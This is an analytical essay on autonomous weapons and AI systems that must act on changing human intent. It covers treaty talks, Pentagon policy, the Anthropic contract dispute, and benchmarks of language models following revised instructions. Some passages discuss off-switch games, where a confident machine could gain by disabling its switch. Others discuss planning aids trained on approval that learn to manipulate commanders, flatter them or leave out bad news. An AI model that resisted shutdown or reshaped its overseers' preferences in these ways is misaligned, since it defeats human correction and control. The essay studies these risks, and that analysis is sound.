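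The review conference in November could have ordered negotiations on a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating it. An all-night session ended without agreement on the morning of November 21, according to the Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). That report attributes the collapse to Russian objections, whereas Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

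The conference told the experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it is binding until the text is finished. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both reactions have some merit. Drafting a whole instrument goes further than drafting its elements, but any one of the 128 members can still block the result or insist that it be voluntary. Supporters could follow the example of the 1997 landmine treaty, which most of the world's governments negotiated after deciding that the convention's rules on mines were too weak. China, Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of a strong ban on autonomous weapons too, at least at first.

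China's proposed ban is narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in their operation, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover hardly anything an army would want to buy. The drone at the river has an off switch, so China's definition would exclude it even if jamming made the switch useless.

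### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first appeared in 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike.

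One provision of the directive comes close to addressing changing intent. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do that, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. The text doesn't specify whether this means intentions at launch or at the time of the strike. A drone that attacks under a limit its commander withdrew after launch would comply under the first reading but not the second. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by adding the word "current" and setting a maximum age for orders.

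Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Several kinds are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved. This is a sensible precaution, but it limits how far a commander can change intent in practice. If bridging trucks fall outside the approved targets and adding them requires new software, a commander who wants to hunt them at 0300 will have to use another weapon.

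The directive excludes cyber operations, mines, unarmed machines and anything that isn't a weapon. That leaves out most decision-support software, which the ICRC's paper also sets aside. But Davidovic argues that software that combines reports and ranks targets can shape a strike as much as the weapon does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. Extending the rules this way would close a large gap, but someone would have to decide whether things like maps and weather forecasts count as part of a weapon.

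A new version of the directive is overdue. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the latest public version appears to be from 2023. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, and favored an update over starting again.

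Annual reviews let the policy keep up with new technology, such as agents that rewrite their own plans, which the Pentagon had barely considered in January 2023. They also let officials loosen the policy every year without asking anyone outside the executive branch, which is a large part of why other governments want a treaty.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the possibility of looser rules in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that speeds up deployment, shortens testing or reduces commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego credited the existing directive with keeping weapons within geographic limits and making sure people can stop them, and that he warned weaker safeguards could lead to friendly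 fire and civilian deaths.

Congress could put such safeguards into law so that a defense secretary couldn't remove them alone. A Senate panel took a first step that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The measure has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

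### The case for accepting imperfect alignment

Hegseth's January strategy aims to put new commercial models in soldiers' hands within 30 days of their public release. One of its projects would develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy also calls for contracts that let the military use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a similar shift, from prioritizing careful governance to prioritizing adoption.

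This reasoning compares risks, and it is sound but limited. An army should adopt an imperfect system if the expected harm from its mistakes is smaller than the expected harm from doing without it. Armies already accept this for rifles, helicopters and junior officers. Nobody proposed doing without company commanders, even though those in Shattuck's study often missed their battalion commander's intent.

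But the result of the comparison depends on the job. If a model misreads a change of plan and sends the fuel trucks to the wrong crossing, the army loses some hours and fuel. If an agent attacks a column of refugees because it misread the same change, no later correction can undo the harm. A single judgment for a whole department can't be right about both cases, and the phrase "imperfect alignment" could describe either one.

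Supporters can also point out that soldiers will find faults that no laboratory would, though this is true only of faults that people notice. A drone strike based on an outdated order may look like a success because it destroyed a real enemy gun. To learn from the mistake, the army would have to record when the strike happened and when the commander changed the order, and somebody would have to compare the two times. A 30-day schedule also leaves little time to test beforehand whether a new model can keep up with such a change.

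Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) agrees that the Pentagon should move faster. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, and calls it a fallacy to blame policies or ethical worries. If he is right, weakening the safeguards would add risk without saving much time.

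Scharre also describes a case in which the army lost speed because a weapon was unsafe. In 2003, U.S. Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. After the second incident, commanders effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. One case can't establish a general rule, but soldiers who stop trusting a system will switch it off, and the army then gets neither safety nor speed from it.

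The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a new command for these weapons. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines in a memo for working out the command's details, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest dispute of the year was over the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic already supplied the U.S. military, but it insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons that choose on their own whom to kill. Hegseth's strategy called for contracts without such limits, and the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on new terms.

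The Pentagon argued that it needed the most capable models, without a company's guardrails, to stay ahead of its rivals. Officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses but objected to the principle, because elected leaders and military commanders, not a private supplier, answer for operations. That objection is strong when intent changes quickly, because a commander who gives a new, lawful order in the middle of a battle shouldn't find that the software's terms of use forbid it.

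Anthropic answered that its models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without a person, and that it wouldn't sell them for a purpose that put soldiers and civilians at risk. It also thought the law hadn't caught up with how much surveillance AI makes possible. The company didn't object to military work in general, and it offered to help with research on making autonomous weapons more reliable. This position is also somewhat persuasive, since a manufacturer usually knows more about a product's faults than its customers do.

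Hegseth's deadline for an agreement passed on February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it heard that case. Neither interim ruling decided whether the government had the right to treat a supplier this way.

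The June memorandum gave the government another way to pressure companies. It directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. A company that insists on its own limits could therefore lose its government work even if nobody calls it a security risk.

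Tests of Claude could help settle the argument about reliability. If it followed changed orders better than officers did, Anthropic's case for its limit on weapons would be weaker, and if it often acted on outdated orders, the Pentagon would have its own reason to want that limit. The tests wouldn't settle who should set the limits. A commander can lift an order to hold fire in seconds, but changing a supplier's terms takes lawyers on both sides, and in this case the two sides couldn't agree.

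## How far intent can be fixed in advance

Anyone who writes a drone's key tasks or an advance control directive assumes that the battle will go roughly as they imagine. Supporters think careful planners will be right often enough, at least for machines with narrow jobs. Critics answer that too many unforeseen situations arise in battle, and that the commander's purpose may also change. Economists and computer scientists have studied both problems, mostly without war in mind.

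### Orders as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this simple agreement is incomplete, because neither side meant that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

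Orders have gaps for much the same reasons. People don't think of everything, and working through the situations they do think of takes time, so a staff with six hours to plan won't get through them all. Some conditions matter but are hard to describe. An officer knows what "unless the enemy has lost heart" means, but no sensor measures it. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Armies fill these gaps with fragmentary orders, but a machine out of radio contact can't receive them.

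Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the problem with a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because vases don't affect its score. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention it. Law and custom supply the missing term, and the worker knows roughly what they require.

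Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's instructions wouldn't help much. If the boxes held urgent supplies for trauma patients, most people would break the vase, but perhaps not if the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution needs machines that can consult norms outside their instructions, since no list of rules will be long enough. An officer consults such norms when interpreting the order "keep the town standing". A language model might do some of this, but a system that only checks a target list and calculates distances can't.

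Supporters of written intent can fairly point out that the economy runs on incomplete contracts, but it also relies on courts and renegotiation to deal with the gaps. A court can make somebody pay for a broken vase, but nobody can undo a military strike after it has happened.

The comparison with contracts offers drafters some practical help. Economists have found that paying people for what is easy to measure can make them neglect what isn't, as when a teacher whose pay depends on test scores teaches to the test. Similarly, a planning program that scores the crossing time to the minute, but has only a rough measure of damage to the town, will tend to accept more damage to save a few minutes. The commander might do better to score the time only as before or after dawn. A contract can also settle who decides what to do in situations its terms don't cover. A directive could do the same by stating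 that the machine holds fire in any such situation, though the software must then be able to detect one.

### Treating the order as evidence

A machine might handle some gaps better if it treated its instructions as evidence of what the commander wanted instead of as a full definition of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so a robot that takes her goal literally may drive into it.

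The algorithm assumes that the engineer chose a goal that would work well in the places she had in mind. In simplified form:

P(stated goal | real goal) ∝ e^(β × V)

*V* is how well a robot pursuing the stated goal would do in those places, judged by the real goal, and β is how good the engineer is at writing goals. The robot works backward from the stated goal to the real goals that could have produced it. A real goal that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behavior on dirt and grass. The stated goal is therefore no evidence of which one the engineer meant, so the robot should be careful around lava.

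This method would help if the hospital by the river moved its patients to a school. The commander may have wanted to protect the building, or to protect the patients wherever they went. While the patients were in the hospital, both aims would have led to the same fire plan. A machine using the method would allow for both aims and, once ambulances gathered at the school, keep shells away from both buildings.

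Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated landscapes. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, but 5 percent of the test map was lava. Robots that planned for the worst plausible version of the goal drove into lava less often than robots that took the goal literally. Both kinds did worse when software first sorted each patch of ground into a known type. The literal robots did worse because the software could mistake lava for the target, and the cautious robots did worse because the sorting made it harder to work out which parts of the goal were uncertain. This is worrying for weapons because target-recognition software may also force an unfamiliar object into a familiar class.

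A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid things that would help. A drone might refuse a useful crossing because nobody had mentioned it. The method also works only if the real goal is among those the software considers. But its main limitation for changing intent is that it recovers only what the commander meant when writing the order. If headquarters cancels a planned crossing at midnight, a drone can't learn that from an order written earlier that evening.

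### Why uncertainty is a reason to ask

A machine that can't be sure what its commander wants may still be able to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has a reason to do so. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human who knows whether the action is good either allows it or switches the robot off.

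Suppose a drone's software estimates a 92 percent chance that the commander still wants a strike. A wanted strike is worth 1, an unwanted one is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Striking at once is worth (0.92 × 1) − (0.08 × 10), or 0.12. If the drone waits, the commander permits the strike only if it is wanted, so waiting is worth 0.92. The difference, 0.80, is the average harm the commander prevents.

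If the software had been certain that the strike was wanted, it would have gained nothing by waiting. If it had also expected the commander to veto good strikes by mistake, disabling the switch would have improved its own score. The result depends on both the machine's uncertainty and the human's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

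A drone's uncertainty about whether an order still holds has to match how often orders change. A drone that was too uncertain would request confirmation of every order and accomplish little.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. At the river, only the drone can see the truck, and only the commander knows whether the crossing is still on. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such differences in knowledge can change whether the machine should let the human switch it off, even if the human is perfectly rational and the machine shares the human's goals.

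In their example, a computer's owner wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has a program to do it. Only the owner knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old-style program | New-style program |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

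If the assistant always asks, the owner can't tell which program the assistant has. The owner's best policy is then to say yes only on the new system, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs old-style programs without asking and asks only about new-style ones, the average rises to 1.75. Requiring the machine always to ask can therefore leave the person it is meant to protect worse off.

If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, though, the human can safely make every decision. A drone should therefore send its picture of the truck along with its request. But jamming may leave room for only a short message, and Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel can sometimes make the machine defer less to the human than it would with no channel.

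Designers don't have to rely on a machine being uncertain about its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking a machine's objectives so that obeying the off switch comes before the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most machines in practice will have settled goals. If so, a ranking like this, or a separate check outside the model, would be a better safeguard than relying on the model to have the right amount of uncertainty.

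### When permission to strike should run out

The Red Cross wants time limits on autonomous weapons, but choosing a limit requires knowing roughly how much harm a mistake could do and how often the commander's intent changes.

Take a drone that is waiting for an enemy gun to appear. The commander's intent changes at random, once every 6 hours on average, and any change makes the strike unwanted. After *T* hours without contact, the chance that the order still holds is

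p = e^(−*T*/6)

With the same values as before, striking is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 10. This is better than holding fire only if *p* is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent. The drone's authority should therefore lapse after 6 × ln(1.1) hours, or about 34 minutes.

Now suppose the drone can reach the commander, who always answers correctly, but asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2 because it takes time and the signal may reveal the drone's position.

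| Time since last contact | Chance the order holds | Strike | Ask first | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | **0.85** | 0.79 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 0.12 | **0.72** | 0 |
| 1 hour | 85% | −0.69 | **0.65** | 0 |
| 6 hours | 37% | −5.95 | **0.17** | 0 |
| 12 hours | 14% | −8.51 | −0.06 | **0** |

For about the first seven minutes, the drone should strike without asking. After that, it should ask first whenever it can. If it can't ask, a strike is still barely worthwhile at 30 minutes but not at 35. If a request might go unanswered and silence means holding fire, asking at 30 minutes is better than striking without asking as long as the chance of an answer is above about 35 percent.

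The expiry time is the average time between changes multiplied by ln(1 + gain/loss). If the loss from an unwanted strike is 100 instead of 10, authority lapses after less than 4 minutes. If the loss is only 1, authority lasts more than 4 hours. If intent changes every hour and the loss is 10, the limit is just under 6 minutes. Nobody can measure these losses precisely, so the 34-minute figure deserves little weight. But under the formula, a commander who wants a drone to keep its authority for three hours has to explain which of the numbers justifies it.

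The example also assumes that holding fire does no harm, which is wrong for a ship under missile attack. If that harm is set at 5, authority lasts about 4 hours and 44 minutes. If it equals the harm of an unwanted strike, authority never lapses. A single expiry time for all weapons would therefore be a mistake.

Some of the other omissions would lengthen the limit. Many changes of intent don't affect a given target, and if only a third do, the limit rises from 34 minutes to about 103. Other omissions would shorten it. The calculation ignores the risk that the supposed gun is a tractor. It also assumes that contact is lost by chance, although an enemy may jam the radio as it attacks, when the commander is likely to change the plan. Losing contact would then be evidence that the order is out of date.

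A favorable average can't make an unlawful strike lawful, because no gain, however large, can outweigh the legal duty to cancel an attack. The expiry time can only restrict strikes that are otherwise permissible.

### What drones in Ukraine do when the radio fails

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, where both sides use millions of drones. According to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025), drones that lose contact with their pilots often go down before they reach the target. In effect, this aborts the attack without anyone deciding to do so.

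Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, interviewed 38 people for the Australian Army, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023, small attack drones mostly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers couldn't cover that whole range, which left persistent gaps along the front. A machine that loses contact may therefore get another chance to receive orders if it waits or turns back.

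A drone's video link seems to be weaker than its control link. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* found that jamming of control signals hadn't broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet, but that video remained a serious vulnerability for both sides. A short "stop" message needs much less radio capacity than live video, so a pilot who has lost the picture may still be able to call off the attack, if the designers have kept a way for the weapon to receive that message.

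Molloy describes two main ways to counter jamming. Fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot in contact with the drone, so the pilot can still act on a change of mind. Autonomous terminal guidance takes over the last part of the flight. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* explains that the drone locks onto the image of a target and can keep flying toward it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine has installed some of these systems in thousands of drones and says that a human must make any strike decision. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand for most of the way.

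On the numbers in the example, continuing after lock-on is reasonable. If the last stretch takes 30 seconds, the chance that the commander's intent changes during it is only about 0.1 percent, and the strike is worth 0.98. The drone would miss a last-second recall, but so would an artillery shell. (The chance that a civilian walks into view is another matter.)

A drone that looks for its own target after losing contact is different, since the search may last much longer and no person has chosen what it will hit. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a report that Ukrainian forces tested such drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Once switched to "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, but the journal treats the report as unconfirmed. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*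 (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small AI computer and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. The software is good evidence of what the drone was built to look for, but weaker evidence of how the drone picked that target.

UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes an adviser who says that jamming over Kyiv blocks Russian drones that depend on satellite or radio guidance, but autonomous ones still strike the city. Long-range drone flights can last hours, but the decision to attack a fixed site may change much less often than a plan for a river crossing. If it changes once a month on average, the same formula gives nearly three days. A long flight is therefore not always a problem for a fixed order, but it may be a serious one when the drone is hunting moving vehicles.

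None of these accounts describes an attack drone that flies home or waits for new orders, as Corbett's reconnaissance drone would. Small attack drones have little battery life for waiting, and few crews would want an armed one to return. The US Department of Defense replaced its autonomous weapons directive in 2023. Under the earlier version, a semi-autonomous weapon that lost contact was not to attack any target that an authorized operator hadn't already selected, so a drone could finish a strike on a chosen truck but not look for another.

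### When the machine changes what the commander wants

A decision aid at headquarters can receive each new order at once, so it seems to avoid most of these problems, but it may also influence the next order. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies machines whose users change their minds, sometimes because of the machine. In one example, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant has to favor either her earlier wishes or her present ones.

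Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Applied to a planning aid at the river, they look like this:

| Whose wishes count | What the aid would serve | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | The original order | It can lock in a purpose the commander has dropped |
| The user's at each moment | The current order | Changing the commander's mind may pay |
| The user's at the end | The commander's verdict after the battle | Changing it may pay even more |
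| Those the user would have had without the machine | A guess at that commander's wishes | It can't help the commander's thinking improve |
| The user's at each moment, with influence forbidden | The current order, without affecting the next | It may leave the aid little to do |
| The user's at the next step only | The next decision | It plans poorly and can still mislead |
| Those of one privileged version of the user | For example, the commander after a night's sleep | Somebody has to choose the version |
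| All versions of the user | Only plans that every version prefers to no help | Often no plan qualifies |

They find that every option either permits unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Armies have an advantage over Alice because the latest lawful order replaces the previous one. This rule largely settles whose wishes count, and is a reason to avoid any directive that a commander can't replace. But it also puts armies in the second row, where a machine may gain by changing the commander's mind.

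For example, suppose developers train a planning aid to maximize the number of plans its commander accepts. The commander cares about the town, which makes good plans hard to find, and so accepts only half of the aid's plans. The aid could start listing the delay each precaution causes at the top of the page and the damage to houses at the bottom. At first this irritates the commander, who accepts only 3 of the next 10 plans instead of 5. But the commander gradually starts to care less about the town, and then accepts 9 in 10. At that rate, the aid makes up the two lost acceptances in five plans and gains from then on.

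The aid can learn to manipulate people without being programmed to. If the training rewards approval over a long enough period and influence raises approval, the training will favor influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for simple cases. Shortening the period removes some of the incentive but can create another. An aid scored on one plan at a time might exaggerate a threat to get that plan accepted, even if the commander trusts it less afterward.

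This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any army's software behaves this way. An aid that isn't trained on the commander's approval lacks this incentive. But Carroll and colleagues point out that language models commonly learn from people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery and leaving out bad news.

Even an aid with nothing to gain can influence its user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference before. They also persist with failing projects because of what they have already invested. A commander who has never weighed the town against the crossing may therefore become attached to the first plan on the screen.

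Some influence is welcome, since staff officers are supposed to change a commander's mind when the facts call for it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging AI systems by the standards of their role instead of one person's preferences at one moment. A planning aid would then have to report the damage to the town even when the commander would rather not hear about it, as a good staff officer would. This seems a better target than approval, though an army would still have to write those standards down, and they would have gaps too.

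An army could fairly easily measure how a planning aid influences commanders' priorities. Commanders would rank their priorities before and after using the aid, while a second group worked from the same facts without it. If the aid's users consistently came to give less weight to priorities that made planning difficult, the army would have a problem, even if every user was satisfied.

### Testing what an order can cover

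Supporters and critics of prior encoding disagree about how often a written directive would fail, and an experiment could measure that. Several teams would get a day to write directives for the same mission. Other officers, who hadn't seen the directives, would then invent 50 surprises, including some changes of purpose. Each surprise would have two versions, one in which news of the change arrived and one in which it didn't. The commander would judge the action each directive produced, alongside the choices of junior officers given only the usual paragraph of intent.

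If the directives did as well as the officers, the critics would be wrong about that mission. They might well be wrong about a torpedo with one target but right about a drone over a town. If both failed mainly when the news didn't arrive, better-written directives wouldn't help much, and the army should spend its money on radios and timers.

Setting the expiry time requires different evidence, which armies could take from their own records. Fragmentary orders are timestamped, and units log when they lose contact. Analysts could count how often a new order would have made a pending strike unwanted, and check whether such orders came more often during jamming. A directive could safely run for hours if these orders came days apart and at random, but even 34 minutes would be too long if they clustered when the radios were down.

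## Whether language models act on an instruction that has changed

A planner that reads orders in plain language is useful in a changing battle only if it acts on the latest order. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from civilian tasks such as word problems, database queries and flight searches. On most of these tasks, models do worse when the user changes the request partway through than when the user states the final version at the start.

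### Building a test with one right answer

The usual method is to take a question with a known answer and turn it into a conversation in which the user changes one of the facts. Suppose the question is how many crates a convoy of six trucks carries at 40 crates per truck. The tester writes a conversation in which the user first says there are eight trucks, gives the load per truck in the next message, and then corrects the eight to six. The model's last reply should be 240. If it is 320, the model has used the number that the user withdrew.

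The tester scores only that last reply, using the original answer key, so nobody has to judge the rest of the conversation. Because the final request matches the original question, the difference between the two scores shows how much the conversation lowered performance. But the method misses any harm a model with real tools would have done before the last message.

### Six changes in seven messages

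In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (July 2026) used this method to test nine models. The user could reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to a related task that kept some of the old details. Each conversation contained two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven messages. The tasks were 200 school mathematics problems, 100 database queries, 100 research questions and 50 faults in real software.

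Here are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models, first with the whole request in one message and then with six changes:

| Task | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.0 → 80.5 | 98 → 82 | 98 → 82 |
| Databases | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 | 72 → 66 |
| Research | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 | 49 → 34 |
| Software | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.5's score fell 18.5 points on mathematics, where it had been almost perfect, but only six points on software. The software drop amounts to three tasks out of 50, so it could easily be chance.

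GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls after each user message (opening a file is one call, running a test is another), and some agents used them all up before finishing. Most of the calls went on searching through the code, and fewer than four in 100 ran or edited anything. Two other models that often hit the limit got 200 calls instead, and scored 72 and 76 percent. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about whether the agents had kept track of the request. (In a battle, of course, a plan that never arrives is also a failure.)

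The kind of change mattered more than the number of messages. On mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 97 percent after two revisions but 87.5 percent after two task switches. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 directly what the user currently wanted. It was right 96 percent of the time after two revisions and 82 percent after two switches. Adding three messages that repeated earlier ones made no difference to its answers.

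Revising a detail resembles changing a limit on force, and switching tasks is closer to changing the purpose. If the pattern carries over to military use, software will handle a new no-fire zone better than a canceled river crossing. The comparison is loose because the new task in these conversations followed naturally from the old one, while a new purpose in battle may reverse the previous one. None of these tests isolates a change of priorities.

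### Longer conversations with more to forget

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, used conversations with more outdated material. In their test, IntentFlux, the user replaces some values and withdraws some requirements. They kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so a model that missed the withdrawal couldn't pass by luck. The user never sums up the final request.

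They ran eight models on 125 tasks in September 2026. When Claude Opus 4.7 got the final request in one message, it earned full credit on 59.2 percent of the tasks, or 74 of them. With light changes it managed 43, and with the heaviest changes 23, or 18.4 percent. The other seven models ended up between 19 and 27 percent. (The starting rate looks worse than it is. Forty-two tasks ask for a summary or a written description, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for one, never earned full credit on any of those, even without changes.)

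Conversation length alone explains little of the drop. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B using an average score that includes partial credit. The model scored 0.778 when the request came in one message, 0.734 in long conversations where the request stayed the same, and 0.469 in equally long conversations where it changed.

However, the long conversations without changes gave the whole task in the first message, while those with changes spread it over several messages, which can lower performance by itself. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of a change, using eight models and 414 tasks. Splitting a request over several messages cut the average score from 91.7 to 55.4 percent, and a change that the user proposed and then accepted cut it by only another 5.6 points.

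Those figures are questionable too, because five of the eight models scored either 42 or 43 percent on the split database tasks, which suggests that something in the setup was capping their scores. Still, the changes themselves probably reduce performance less than IntentFlux's 0.734 and 0.469 suggest.

### Why old conclusions outlive the order behind them

A model that plans over several messages rereads its own earlier replies along with the user's messages. Suppose the user writes that the brigade will cross the north bridge, and the model replies that the bridge must bear tanks, that engineers should strengthen it, and that fuel trucks should wait on the near bank. Headquarters then cancels the crossing. The cancellation contradicts the user's statement but not the line about the fuel trucks, which still looks like a sensible part of the plan.

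Summarizing a long conversation doesn't help if the summary preserves the same mistake. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested two existing tools that compress long conversations. The model scored 0.354 with one and 0.392 with the other, compared with 0.367 without either.

Their own remedy, StateForge, keeps an explicit list of the requirements still in force. After each message, a tracking model updates the list. It marks which entries the user stated and which the model derived from them, so that when a requirement goes, its consequences can go too. The main model then sees the list just before it answers. This raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. (The comparison has its own baseline, so it isn't comparable with the 0.469 above.)

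Supplying the correct list raised the score to 0.549, so mistakes in the list had lowered it by about 0.08. Even with the correct list, the model still had the old conversation in its context and scored far below the 0.778 it reached when the request came in one message.

The list itself may explain less of the improvement than these numbers suggest. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment, a plain recap with the same computing budget scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement seems to come from restating the current request in some form. In a separate test with live tools, changes to the request lowered the average score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the average was 0.720 when the user restated the whole request at the end. Tack and colleagues likewise raised GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 75 percent on database tasks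 with two switches by restating the full request at every turn.

This matters for fragmentary orders, which save radio time but leave the reader to work out which parts of the original order still apply. Software could rebuild the complete order from the fragment and show it to the commander before planning from it. The "why" entries in a formal order language would help with this.

### Changes that arrive partway through a job

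An agent has usually done something by the time the user changes their mind. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), an early test of how agents handle such changes, used customer-service conversations in which the customer moved from one goal to another. On airline tasks, GPT-4o "recovered" from 92.2 percent of the shifts and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6 percent. An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the customer to a human, even if it didn't achieve the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less often than GPT-4o, at 79.2 percent, but scored higher on the tasks themselves (69.9 against 59.5 percent).

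In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a test called InterruptBench to interrupt six models during 165 tasks on working copies of websites. The user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement, usually when the agent was about 60 percent of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six, completed about 55 percent of the tasks in which the user added a requirement.

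One failure closely resembles acting on a stale order. A user asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to a university, then changed the starting point. The agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the map's search box, so its final comparison was accurate for the original trip rather than the one the user now wanted.

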